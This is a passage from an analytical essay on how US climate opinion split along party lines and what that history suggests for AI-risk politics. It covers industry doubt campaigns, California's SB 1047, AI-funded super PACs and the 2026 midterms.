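McCright and Dunlap used ten Gallup polls, one each March, with about 1,000 adults in each. With roughly 400 people per party, sampling error can easily shift a single year's gap by seven points, so they tested the whole decade at once. They measured how strongly party predicted the answers to four questions: whether warming had begun, whether people caused it, whether it worried the respondent a great deal, and whether it would seriously threaten the respondent's way of life. Party became a stronger predictor of all four answers over the decade, even after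 they controlled for age, sex, race, income, education, churchgoing and sympathy with the environmental movement.

The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. Legal Planet's figure of about 25 points in 2001 was for the threat of climate change, and the gap that year over whether warming had begun was less than half as large. The gaps in the latest polls differ less. In March 2026, Gallup found that 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans blamed human pollution for warming, a gap of 62 points. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports a gap of 54 points on a similar question this year. Gallup reports answers for only two causes, human and natural. Pew also let people say that there was no solid evidence of warming or that they weren't sure, which helps explain why only 48 percent of all Pew respondents blamed human activity, compared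 with 64 percent of Gallup's.

87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans told Pew they wanted the federal government to do more about the climate. In the decade Pew has asked about this, the gap has never been below 51 points, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

### How a steady average can hide a split

Responses to Gallup's question about the cause of warming are an unusually clear example of how a national average can barely change while the parties move far apart.

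| Share blaming human pollution | 2001 | 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 72% | 90% | +18 |
| Independents | 59% | 65% | +6 |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% | −24 |
| Average, if the groups were equal in size | 61% | 61% | 0 |
| Party gap | 20 points | 62 points | +42 |

The gains among Democrats and independents add up to 24 points, the same amount that Republicans lost. If the three groups were equal in size, the average would be 61 percent in both years. They aren't exactly equal, and the national figure rose from 61 to 64 percent. Someone who followed only that figure would think 25 years of argument had changed hardly anyone's mind.

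The partisan gap widened between 1998 and 2008 mostly because Democrats became convinced that warming had begun. By Guber's figures, the share of Democrats who thought so rose by 30 points, while the share of Republicans fell by 6. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, the LessWrong post that used Guber's research as a lesson for AI, said that half of the public had become substantially more skeptical, which is mostly wrong for that decade.

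The Republican share then fell 13 points in two years. On this question Republicans are now about where they were in 2010, and Democrats have moved further away from them. Worry has followed a similar course. Gallup found that from 2009 to 2016 an average of 49 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans worried a great deal about warming. Since 2017 the averages have been 69 percent for Democrats and 11 percent for Republicans, whose figure had little room to fall further.

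A warning that persuades only one party widens the gap between the two, but it also leaves more people persuaded than before. The publicity becomes a real loss if the other party's voters turn against the warning, or if its politicians conclude that they can safely oppose any remedy.

### Before and after *An Inconvenient Truth*

*An Inconvenient Truth* opened in May 2006. In Gallup's poll two months earlier, the partisan gap over whether global warming had begun was already 25 points, up from 11 in 2001, so nearly half of the gap's growth between 2001 and 2010 came before the film's release.

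The gap between the parties did not grow in the film's first year. If anything, Republicans were slightly more likely in March 2007 than before to say that warming had begun. The publicity also seems to have raised public concern. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about warming rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 41 percent in 2007. *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S.*, an article in the magazine *Environment*, describes how the film's Academy Award and Gore's Nobel Peace Prize brought the issue more attention in 2007. By 2008 public concern had returned to levels last seen in the late 1990s.

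The biggest fall among Republicans came later, between March 2008 and March 2009, when the share who thought warming had begun dropped by 11 points. In that year the financial system nearly collapsed, John McCain ran for president on a promise to cap carbon emissions and lost, and Barack Obama took office with a Democratic Congress that was about to write a climate bill. Any of these could have contributed. A delayed reaction to Gore is also possible, but that explanation would have to account for the two-year delay.

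Guber was harder on Gore than these dates seem to justify. She thought it "tempting to suggest" that he and other activists had emboldened their opponents, and she argued that attempts to make an issue more prominent often provoke opposition. Yet some of her best evidence points to a broader cause. Average worry about air and water pollution rose and fell alongside worry about warming from 1989 to 2010, and Gore's film was not about water pollution. She concluded that the changes in opinion must come from more than a backlash against Gore or the scientists' emails leaked in late 2009.

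The parties also split over the other environmental problems, though the split over warming was the widest. Guber combined worry about warming and the five other problems into a single scale from 0 to 18, and estimated the gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat who were otherwise alike. The gap was about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010. The dispute over warming may have spread to issues such as rivers and rainforests, but the parties' general drift apart probably accounts for some of the split over those issues.

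### Why better-informed voters disagreed more

McCright and Dunlap pooled the ten polls and divided people by how well they said they understood global warming. The Republicans who said they understood it best were the furthest from the Democrats in their views, which is evidence against the idea that Republicans doubted global warming because they hadn't heard enough about it.

| Share saying warming had begun, 2001–2010 | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
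| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand it "very well" | 79% | 37% | 42 points |
| Understand it less well | 62% | 44% | 18 points |

Self-reported understanding is a poor measure of knowledge, since someone who listens to two hours of talk radio a day may feel very well informed. Education is less open to this objection, and it showed a weaker form of the same pattern. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 19 points among people without a college degree and 34 points among graduates. Graduates in both parties were more likely than non-graduates to say that warming had begun, but the difference was small among Republicans and 19 points among Democrats. The Monkey Cage's *You Want More Epistemic Closure?* (2011) included graphs showing the same pattern for liberals and conservatives.

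Political scientists usually explain the partisan split on climate with party cues. Most people can't check a climate model, so they rely on someone they trust. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, a review of this research, adds that voters may follow cues mechanically, with little attention to whether they are accurate. People who follow the news hear more cues, so once party leaders disagree, these voters end up further apart than those who rarely pay attention.

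A Republican who reads a lot about climate change learns what Republican leaders think of it, but also that the proposed remedies involve taxes, regulations and treaties. Such a reader could instead become skeptical because they dislike those remedies, without following anyone's lead.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tried to separate leaders' influence from deeper convictions by comparing two subjects where many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. The amount of news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution, which suggests that their doubts about evolution don't come from political news.

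The comparison with evolution doesn't rule out dislike of the remedies as a cause of the climate split, because evolution has no remedies to dislike. Tesler's comparisons over time and between countries are more helpful. In the 1990s, before the media presented warming as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it, even though they already disliked regulation. The United States was also the only country he studied where political interest predicted both more skepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. If a general conservative dislike of regulation were enough to explain the split, attentive conservatives elsewhere should have reacted the same way.

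### Democratic or Republican leaders?

The evidence that leaders mattered is fairly strong, but it is harder to say which leaders did. *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) tracked Americans' concern about climate change from 2002 to 2010 and tested several possible influences on it. Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect on the national level of concern, and spreading scientific information had very little. The amount of news coverage also had an effect, but coverage itself depended largely on what leaders were doing and on the economy.

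They were explaining the country's overall concern, so their result can't show what moved Republicans in particular. A leader's speech could raise concern in one party and lower it in the other, and much of the effect would cancel out in the total.

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, examined whether messages from party leaders influenced climate skepticism. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of skepticism, by quarter from 2001 to 2014 and by year from 1986 to 2014. They then used software to measure how often possible influences, including messages from each party's leaders, appeared in news stories. Skepticism changed along with those messages, including among Republican voters, and the association was strongest for messages from Democrats. They also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 people to check whether the messages were the cause.

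Merkley and Stecula called their explanation a backlash. A Republican who keeps seeing Democrats on the news demand action on climate change learns that it is a Democratic cause and backs away from it, even if no Republican leader says anything. The LessWrong commenter who worried about what would happen if Andrew Yang made AI safety a Democratic issue was describing something similar, and Merkley and Stecula's research is the best support in the climate record for that fear.

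A weakness of this result is that Democratic politicians talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a bill. At those times, Republicans in Congress are also fighting the bill, industry is lobbying against it, and voters are hearing what it would cost. A statistical model can adjust for these influences only as well as they are measured, and software that counts statements in news stories will miss much of what Republican voters hear from talk radio, neighbors and church.

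The campaigner George Marshall raised a broader objection in Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*, a reply to an essay in which Merkley and Stecula blamed the split on cues from liberal leaders. He argued that people's attitudes grow out of their biases, experience and worldview, and that group identity then amplifies those attitudes. He also thought climate change was unlikely to unite people because it is dispersed and costly to deal with. This plausibly explains why climate is a difficult cause, but it doesn't explain why the parties agreed in 1998 and disagreed in 2010, since human psychology was the same in both years.

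### The rival explanations and their timing

Each of the main explanations implies something about when the gap should have opened.

| Explanation | When the gap should open | How well the polls fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic leaders adopted the cause | When Democrats become its most visible advocates, especially in 2006–2007 and 2009 | Poorly for the film's first year; well for 2009 |
| Republican leaders opposed action | After Republicans won Congress in 1994, or after George W. Bush took office in 2001 | Poorly for the 1990s; well after 2001 |
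| Organized doubt | In the early 1990s, when the campaigns began | Poorly, unless the effect was slow or indirect |
| Policies clashed with conservative values | Once binding limits were on the table, by 1997, and in other countries too | Poorly in the 1990s and abroad; better once Congress was voting on limits |
| The parties drifted apart on everything | Gradually, across many issues | Well in part, but the climate gap was unusually wide |

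Of the possible causes, organized doubt fits the timing of the split least well. McCright and Dunlap traced it to the early 1990s, when conservative think tanks, funded by oil and coal companies and conservative foundations, began promoting a small number of scientists who disputed the evidence. Reporters who felt obliged to present two sides gave these scientists far more attention than their work deserved. After the Kyoto conference, many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking the science, with ExxonMobil the main exception. If the companies had influenced voters directly, the partisan gap should have opened in the 1990s and perhaps narrowed afterwards, but it did neither.

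The campaigners may still have contributed to the split by persuading politicians, who later persuaded voters. According to McCright and Dunlap, Republican leaders in Congress began promoting the same dissenting scientists after 1994. An industry's own documents are better evidence of its aims than a poll, since the people polled may never have heard of its think tanks.

The timing of Republican leaders' opposition also fits poorly, since the attacks on climate science in Congress came several years before Republican voters changed their views. This delay is easier to explain, because climate change hardly came up in the 2000 presidential campaign and voters can't follow a cue they haven't noticed. The gap between the parties widened during Bush's presidency, as his administration disputed the science and the environmental movement campaigned against him. From 2004 onward, media attention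 was far above its 1997 peak.

Climate was not the only issue that split the parties, because they were drifting apart in general. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, note that climate rose as a political issue while American politics was becoming more polarized, and that the two trends followed much the same path. This agrees with Schmidt and colleagues' argument that voters divided over whole areas of policy at once. But Guber found that when Gallup asked about roughly a dozen national problems in 2010, including health care, terrorism and the economy, the parties disagreed more about global warming than about any other problem. The partisan gap on illegal immigration was the closest to the gap on the environment in general. Something about climate, or about how politicians fought over it, added to the general trend.

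The most likely explanation is that Democratic and Republican leaders took visible and opposite sides on climate change, and voters moved toward the leaders they trusted and perhaps away from the ones they didn't. Merkley and Stecula give more weight to Democrats' messages, while McCright and Dunlap say more about what Republicans and their allies did. The polls can't show how much each party contributed to the split.

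They do cast doubt on the strategists' argument that publicity comes first and leaders then take sides. Guber points out that votes in Congress on environmental issues had always tended to follow party lines, as studies from the 1970s had found. For years ordinary voters took little notice. In large part, publicity told them about a disagreement their leaders already had. This makes it important to know where legislators stand on AI risk before a campaign reaches the public.

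### What polls over time cannot show

Researchers can't rerun the years from 2001 to 2010 without Gore, or with a Republican president who believed the scientists, so they can only look for things that changed together. They also have little data. Merkley and Stecula's quarterly series has at most 56 points, and their yearly series has 29. Several of the suspected causes also rose at the same time, particularly in 2009.

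Voters can also influence leaders. A senator who notices that Republican primary voters distrust climate policy has a good reason to attack it. McCright and Dunlap describe how skepticism became a test for Republican candidates in the 2010 elections. Leaders may have first persuaded voters to doubt climate change and then had to match their skepticism.

The share of Republicans who believe that humans are warming the planet can also fall because believers leave the party. If 50 out of 100 Republicans believe it and 20 of those believers leave, 30 of the remaining 80 believe it, and the figure falls from 50 percent to about 38 without anyone changing their mind about the climate. Some political scientists think that this kind of re-sorting explains much of the division between the parties. Gallup interviews different people each year, so its polls can't separate re-sorting from changes of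 mind. Only a survey that returns to the same people, or an experiment, can do that.

### Scientists and politicians as messengers

If Democratic politicians put Republicans off, strategists might prefer to have scientists deliver the warning. Republicans trust scientists more than their views on climate would suggest. The Spokesman-Review reported that in an October 2025 poll of 5,111 adults, 65 percent of Republicans and 90 percent of Democrats had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. This 25-point gap was less than half the gap over whether people are causing climate change, and it had been about the same size in every survey since 2021.

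People can trust scientists without agreeing with them. Only 21 percent of Republicans told Pew in 2026 that warming was mostly due to human activity. Even if all of them were among the 65 percent of Republicans who trust scientists, more than 40 percent of Republicans would trust scientists in general without accepting their main conclusion about the climate.

This fits Brulle and colleagues' finding that scientific information barely affected public concern. One explanation, quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, is that a confident performer with a good story will always beat "a nervous scientist who cannot speak without caveats and uncertainties". Another is that people listen mainly to those around them. In econometrician Magnus's model of American opinion on climate, social pressure mattered much more than the media. When Republicans controlled all the news in the model, concern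 in Democratic counties rose slightly.

Scientists therefore look like fairly safe but rather weak messengers, and they have little control over who else gets quoted. News coverage of climate change depended heavily on what political leaders were doing, so scientists who hoped to reach a large audience needed politicians to take up the issue, and the politicians then became part of the story.

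## Company documents and spending records: industry campaigns on climate and AI

Industry propaganda is a poor explanation for the timing of the voter split over climate, but polls can't show what the industry was trying to do. Fossil fuel companies left internal memos, budgets and scientific reports. AI companies have left fewer such documents so far, though the political groups that they and their investors fund must report their election spending. Both kinds of record are relevant to the strategists' argument, because an industry may fight regulation no matter how carefully activists behave.

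### The climate counter-campaign

Manufacturers, oil companies, carmakers and electric utilities formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989, the year after Hansen testified. Through the 1990s it lobbied against binding limits on emissions and told politicians and reporters that scientists did not yet understand the role of greenhouse gases. But its own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft primer that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied", although they thought the amount of warming was still uncertain. They also found the leading contrarian theories unconvincing, but the coalition cut that passage before it distributed the primer, as Andrew Revkin reported in The New York Times in 2009.

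In April 1998, a few months after negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, staff of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, drafted a "Global Climate Science Communications Plan" with help from people at Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several conservative groups. They wrote that victory would come when average citizens recognized the uncertainties in climate science, and when the treaty's supporters appeared "out of touch with reality". They proposed to recruit and train five scientists who would seem like new voices because they had no long record in the climate debate. The New York Times obtained the draft within weeks. The draft is good evidence of what the participants wanted but weaker evidence of what they did, since a leaked plan may never be funded.

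Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave his party similar advice in 2002. He thought Republicans were most vulnerable on the environment. He wrote that voters still believed scientists disagreed about global warming, and would change their views if they came to think the matter was settled. Republicans should therefore keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue", even though he could see the scientific debate closing against them. He also recommended repeating Byrd and Hagel's complaint that Kyoto exempted developing countries, and called international fairness "the emotional home run". In 2019 Luntz told a group of Democratic senators that he had been wrong about the climate and asked people to stop using the memo.

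The industry campaigners had an advantage because keeping a question open is much easier than settling it in their favor. A company that wants to stop a climate rule needs only enough doubt for a senator to say that the country should wait for better evidence, even if the company can't prove that the planet isn't warming.

Companies also funded think tanks that spread doubt about climate science, because doubt is more credible from someone who doesn't sell oil. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, calculated in *Smoke, Mirrors and Hot Air* (2007) that ExxonMobil had given nearly $16 million to 43 such organizations between 1998 and 2005.

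Some of the intermediaries later made opposition to climate policy part of being a good Republican. From 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group founded by the Koch brothers, asked politicians to sign a pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue. About 400 officeholders had signed by 2013. Politicians could sign without holding any opinion about the science, and those who broke the pledge gave their next primary opponent an issue to use against them.

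### What Exxon knew

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes used ExxonMobil's own documents to test one possible defense of the companies, that the science really was uncertain and a business may honestly hold a minority view. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017) classified 187 documents by what they conveyed about whether warming was real and caused by people. It found that 83 percent of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80 percent of its internal documents acknowledged human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of its "advertorials", paid opinion pieces in The New York Times, did so, and 81 percent of them expressed doubt.

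ExxonMobil accused Supran and Oreskes of choosing documents to suit their conclusion. A more specific problem was that Mobil had placed many of the advertorials, Exxon had done most of the early research, and the companies merged only in 1999. Mobil's advertorials therefore couldn't show that Exxon had contradicted its own research. Supran and Oreskes returned to the archives and argued in a 2020 follow-up that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public before the merger, and that the combined company had done so afterwards.

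They then worked with the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf to check how accurate the research was. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (2023) compared the forecasts that the company's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the test. On average, they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 degrees Celsius per decade, which matched the projections of academic and government scientists. Their average "skill score" was 72 percent, where 100 would be a perfect match. The forecasts Hansen showed the Senate in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

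So the company was advertising doubts that its own scientists had largely put aside. This is stronger evidence of bad faith than anything in the polls, but it doesn't show how many minds the advertisements changed.

The total cost of the effort is also hard to estimate. In *Institutionalizing Delay* (2014), the sociologist Robert Brulle found that 91 organizations that opposed climate action together took in just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. That figure is their total income, and many of them spent most of their time on taxes, health care or schools, so some readers were wrong to conclude that conservatives were spending nearly a billion dollars a year on climate denial. Brulle could trace only about $64 million a year to particular foundations, and much of that money wasn't specifically for climate work either. The amount spent on opposing climate action was less than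 $900 million a year, but nobody outside the organizations knows how much less.

The industry spent a lot of its money on advertising and lobbying that didn't dispute the science. In 1997, the Global Climate Coalition and its allies launched an advertising campaign against Kyoto that focused on energy prices and the exemption for developing countries. Its reported budget was $13 million. In *The Climate Lobby* (2018), Brulle counted more than $2 billion of federal lobbying on climate between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms outspent environmental groups and the renewable energy industry by about ten to one. A lobbyist can make an economic argument, even an exaggerated one, that a bill will close a factory in a senator's state without disputing the greenhouse effect.

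The industry was also less united than people remember. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1997, Shell followed in 1998, and Ford, General Motors and Texaco had left by 2000. The coalition closed in 2002, and by 2007 several large companies were asking Congress for a cap on emissions.

### Baum's forecast for AI

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, asked whether AI companies would do the same. His paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) defines *politicized skepticism* as doubt that people express in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. Its opposite, intellectual skepticism, is essential to research. A single remark can be both, depending on the speaker's motives. Outsiders usually have to guess at those, but ExxonMobil is a rare case where they can check.

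Baum traced the practice of spreading doubt to the tobacco industry in the 1950s, and from there to disputes over acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals. He expected companies to do the same with superintelligence if building advanced AI became profitable and regulation threatened the profits. Large corporations were already doing the research, and they had enough money for a campaign as big as tobacco's. Many computer scientists were already skeptical, so the companies wouldn't have to invent the doubt. Researchers had made grand promises about AI before, lost their funding when the promises failed, and learned to be wary of anyone talking about superhuman machines.

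He thought such a campaign could work even better than the one on climate. The people who know most about advanced AI are often the ones building it, and a restriction would cost them and their employers money, whereas the agronomists who grow tobacco don't study lung cancer. Climate projections also rest on physics that a student can demonstrate in a laboratory. No similar experiment is possible for a machine that doesn't exist yet and might be catastrophic if it did, so experts may never reach the consensus that climate scientists did. Some AI companies also own the social networks and search engines where people would look for answers.

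Baum also gave reasons why AI companies might not run a disinformation campaign. Companies generally promote doubt only when profits are at stake, and in 2018 nobody knew whether general AI would be profitable. The founders of Google and Facebook held most of the voting power in their companies and could ignore shareholders who wanted such a campaign (though leaders at both had already expressed some skepticism about the risk). A survey had found 45 projects to build general AI, and only two of them dismissed the dangers. Baum noted that companies might do better by sounding worried. A firm that talks gravely about the risk looks responsible, much as oil companies do when they advertise their wind farms, and legislators may then leave it alone. A firm might also call its own systems safe and its rivals' dangerous.

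At that time Baum found only hints of politicized skepticism about AI, so his second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), dealt with what to do before a campaign began. It argued that preventing false beliefs is worth more than correcting them. Baum relied on experiments in which people read a story about a fire and then learned that one detail, the presence of volatile chemicals, was false. They could repeat the correction, but many still blamed the chemicals when asked what caused the fire. People seem to remember false information and keep using it after it has been corrected.

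The first method of prevention he proposed was to educate scholars, celebrities and journalists with large audiences. As an example of what could go wrong, he quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said that nobody was trying to build general AI as far as he knew, although there was such a project at Pinker's own university.

The evidence for prevention is weaker than the evidence that false beliefs are hard to correct. Psychologists can study corrections in a laboratory, but stopping a rumor from spreading depends on institutions and on who talks to whom, and Baum admitted that few people had studied it. The fire experiments also concern a plain matter of fact. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous is still in dispute, so a strategist who tries to prevent "misinformation" about it may suppress honest disagreement.

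### SB 1047, 2024

The first large test of the forecast was in California. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

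OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should make rules about national security. Anthropic first asked for changes. After Wiener made many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

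Some of the opposition misled people about the bill. Investors and start-up founders claimed that it could put developers in prison for failing to predict how others would misuse a model. The draft had instead made it perjury to lie deliberately in a safety certification, and Wiener removed even that provision in August. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the danger itself, calling existential risk an illusion that a few think tanks were promoting. He had been saying such things for years and may well have believed them. If so, his skepticism was intellectual under Baum's definition, even if Meta found it useful.

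Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, so the bill's opponents won without persuading him there was nothing to worry about.

SB 1047 weakens the case for quiet work. A small number of researchers and advocates helped write the bill without a mass movement behind them, but the industry still organized against it as soon as it looked likely to pass. Companies likewise formed their coalition on global warming when a treaty became possible, long before most voters had an opinion about one.

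### Leading the Future and Public First

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

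The network wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its organizers argue that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. Stan (2026) describes the network's aim in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

A few months later, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network called Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to its nonprofit arm in February 2026 and promised another $20 million in July, as reported in Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). The company argued for the first gift on the grounds that AI developers have a duty to make sure the technology serves the public, and that most of the political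 money was going to the other side. It prohibited spending the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC.

AI developers, investors and executives had given over $180 million to such groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The center, which wants stricter limits on money in politics, compares the AI industry to "Big Oil" but finds a closer model in the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund in 2024, used it to punish hostile candidates, and gave money to friendly ones in both parties.

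Each AI network copied the last part, with one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table's totals come from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tally of federal election filings through November 11, 2026.

| Network | Democratic arm | Republican arm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future (lighter regulation) | $19.7 million | $16.3 million | $36.0 million |
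| Public First (stronger regulation) | $18.9 million | $7.9 million | $26.8 million |
| Leading the Future, without the Bores race | $11.5 million | $16.3 million | $27.8 million |
| Public First, without the Bores race | $3.9 million | $7.9 million | $11.8 million |

The last two rows exclude Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was running for Congress, because he accounted for so much of the spending. Without him, the network that wants more regulation spent twice as much through its Republican arm as through its Democratic one. In July its nonprofit also began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Strategists who want to avoid a partisan split have been recommending roughly this approach.

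Other counts are higher. Molly White, a writer who runs a tracker called Tech Influence Watch, puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Her total includes groups outside the two networks. These federal figures exclude elections for state office, for which Meta set up its own super PACs in 2025. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have ordinary company PACs, which gave less than $1 million each.

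The largest AI companies don't form a single bloc. The nearest equivalent in climate politics would be BP paying for advertisements against Exxon's favorite candidates, which BP didn't do even after it left the Global Climate Coalition. Anthropic still has products to sell, though, and its rivals suspect its motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused it of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it. The charge is hard to test, because a company that sincerely feared the technology and one that wanted to burden its competitors might support the same bill.

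### The 2026 midterms

The biggest fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had shown legislators the opposition they might face for writing an AI law, but it had not gained a vote against such laws.

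After that the networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, which he attributes to public anger about data centers and jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. These are the main races where AI money faced real competition. The amounts are from PaidForPolitics, Sataua and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

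| Race | Money for lighter regulation | Money for stronger regulation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Bores | $15.0 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout, from the Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
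| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina, the Democrat, Annie Andrews, mocked her opponent, Graham, as "Data Center Darline" for having the industry's support. Counts of the money behind Graham range from about $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

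Public First had a reason to exaggerate. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and in the closest races most Republicans backed by AI money lost, whichever side the money came from. Public First's losing candidates included Singer and Marques. Candidates who lose in a bad year for their party may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The ballot measures on data centers are better evidence because they didn't involve a candidate's party. Voters rejected the data centers in 40 of 41 measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. Voters on the ballot measures were mostly deciding about large buildings that can raise the price of electricity, not about extinction.

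Win rates are even less informative. In the general-election races called by mid-November, 69 percent of the money for lighter regulation and 77 percent of the money for stronger regulation had backed winners. White explains that the crypto and AI groups get such figures by giving fairly small amounts to candidates who are almost sure to win, which buys goodwill and improves the groups' record.

In the Florida race, the industry's network supported the Democrat and the safety network supported the Republican. Overall, though, pro-AI groups favored Republicans. In late October, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million from these groups for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats.

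### Fighting regulation without denying the risk

Baum was right that large profits and a threat of regulation would bring large political spending. Campaign Legal Center reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are each valued at close to $1 trillion, and legislators had started writing rules for them. Baum also expected the money to be spent on promoting doubt about the danger, but so far little of it has visibly been used that way.

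Leading the Future argues about who should regulate AI and how lightly, but much of its advertising hasn't been about AI. Its Democratic arm attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the federal immigration agency, because that would bother Democratic voters in Manhattan. An affiliated nonprofit has run advertisements about the benefits of AI, which Baum had listed as one of an industry's options. Election filings show how much a group spent and which candidate it supported or opposed, but not what its advertisements claimed. Nonprofits can also hide their donors, and none of these totals would include a quiet program of funding skeptical scholars.

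AI executives would have some trouble denying the risk now, because in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. No oil company began by warning that its product might end civilization. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said in a survey that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". A chief executive's warning is useful to campaigners and hard to retract, but as Baum foresaw, it can also make a company look too responsible to need regulating.

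The clearest denial comes from investors. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". Transformer reports that he has since dismissed efforts to publicize the risk as "propaganda" paid for with "dark money". He is also one of Leading the Future's largest donors. This looks much like the climate pattern, in which the same people paid for the lobbying and spread the doubt. But there are no private papers, like those in the ExxonMobil archive, in which Andreessen or his firm accepts the danger he disputes in public. Without them, nobody can tell whether his doubts about the risk are a result of his investments in AI or part of the reason for them.

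Critics have attacked the people giving the warnings more often than the idea itself. Sacks and Andreessen both suggested that people warning about AI had ulterior motives, and climate skeptics had long accused scientists of exaggerating to get grants. Such attacks can work without any argument about the technology, and a safety network with $40 million from an AI company is vulnerable to them.

Appeals to party identity have begun too, on a small scale. White reports that in the Kansas Senate race, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that praised AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit. AI groups spent only $81,000 on the Republican, Roger Marshall, and he lost. But the advertisement presented AI regulation to Republican voters as a left-wing Democratic cause, the same association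 that did so much damage to climate policy. If Baum is right that false beliefs are hard to remove, campaigners who want Republican support have more reason to reach those voters before such advertisements become common than to answer them afterwards.

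## Issues and countries that escaped the split, and what the split cost

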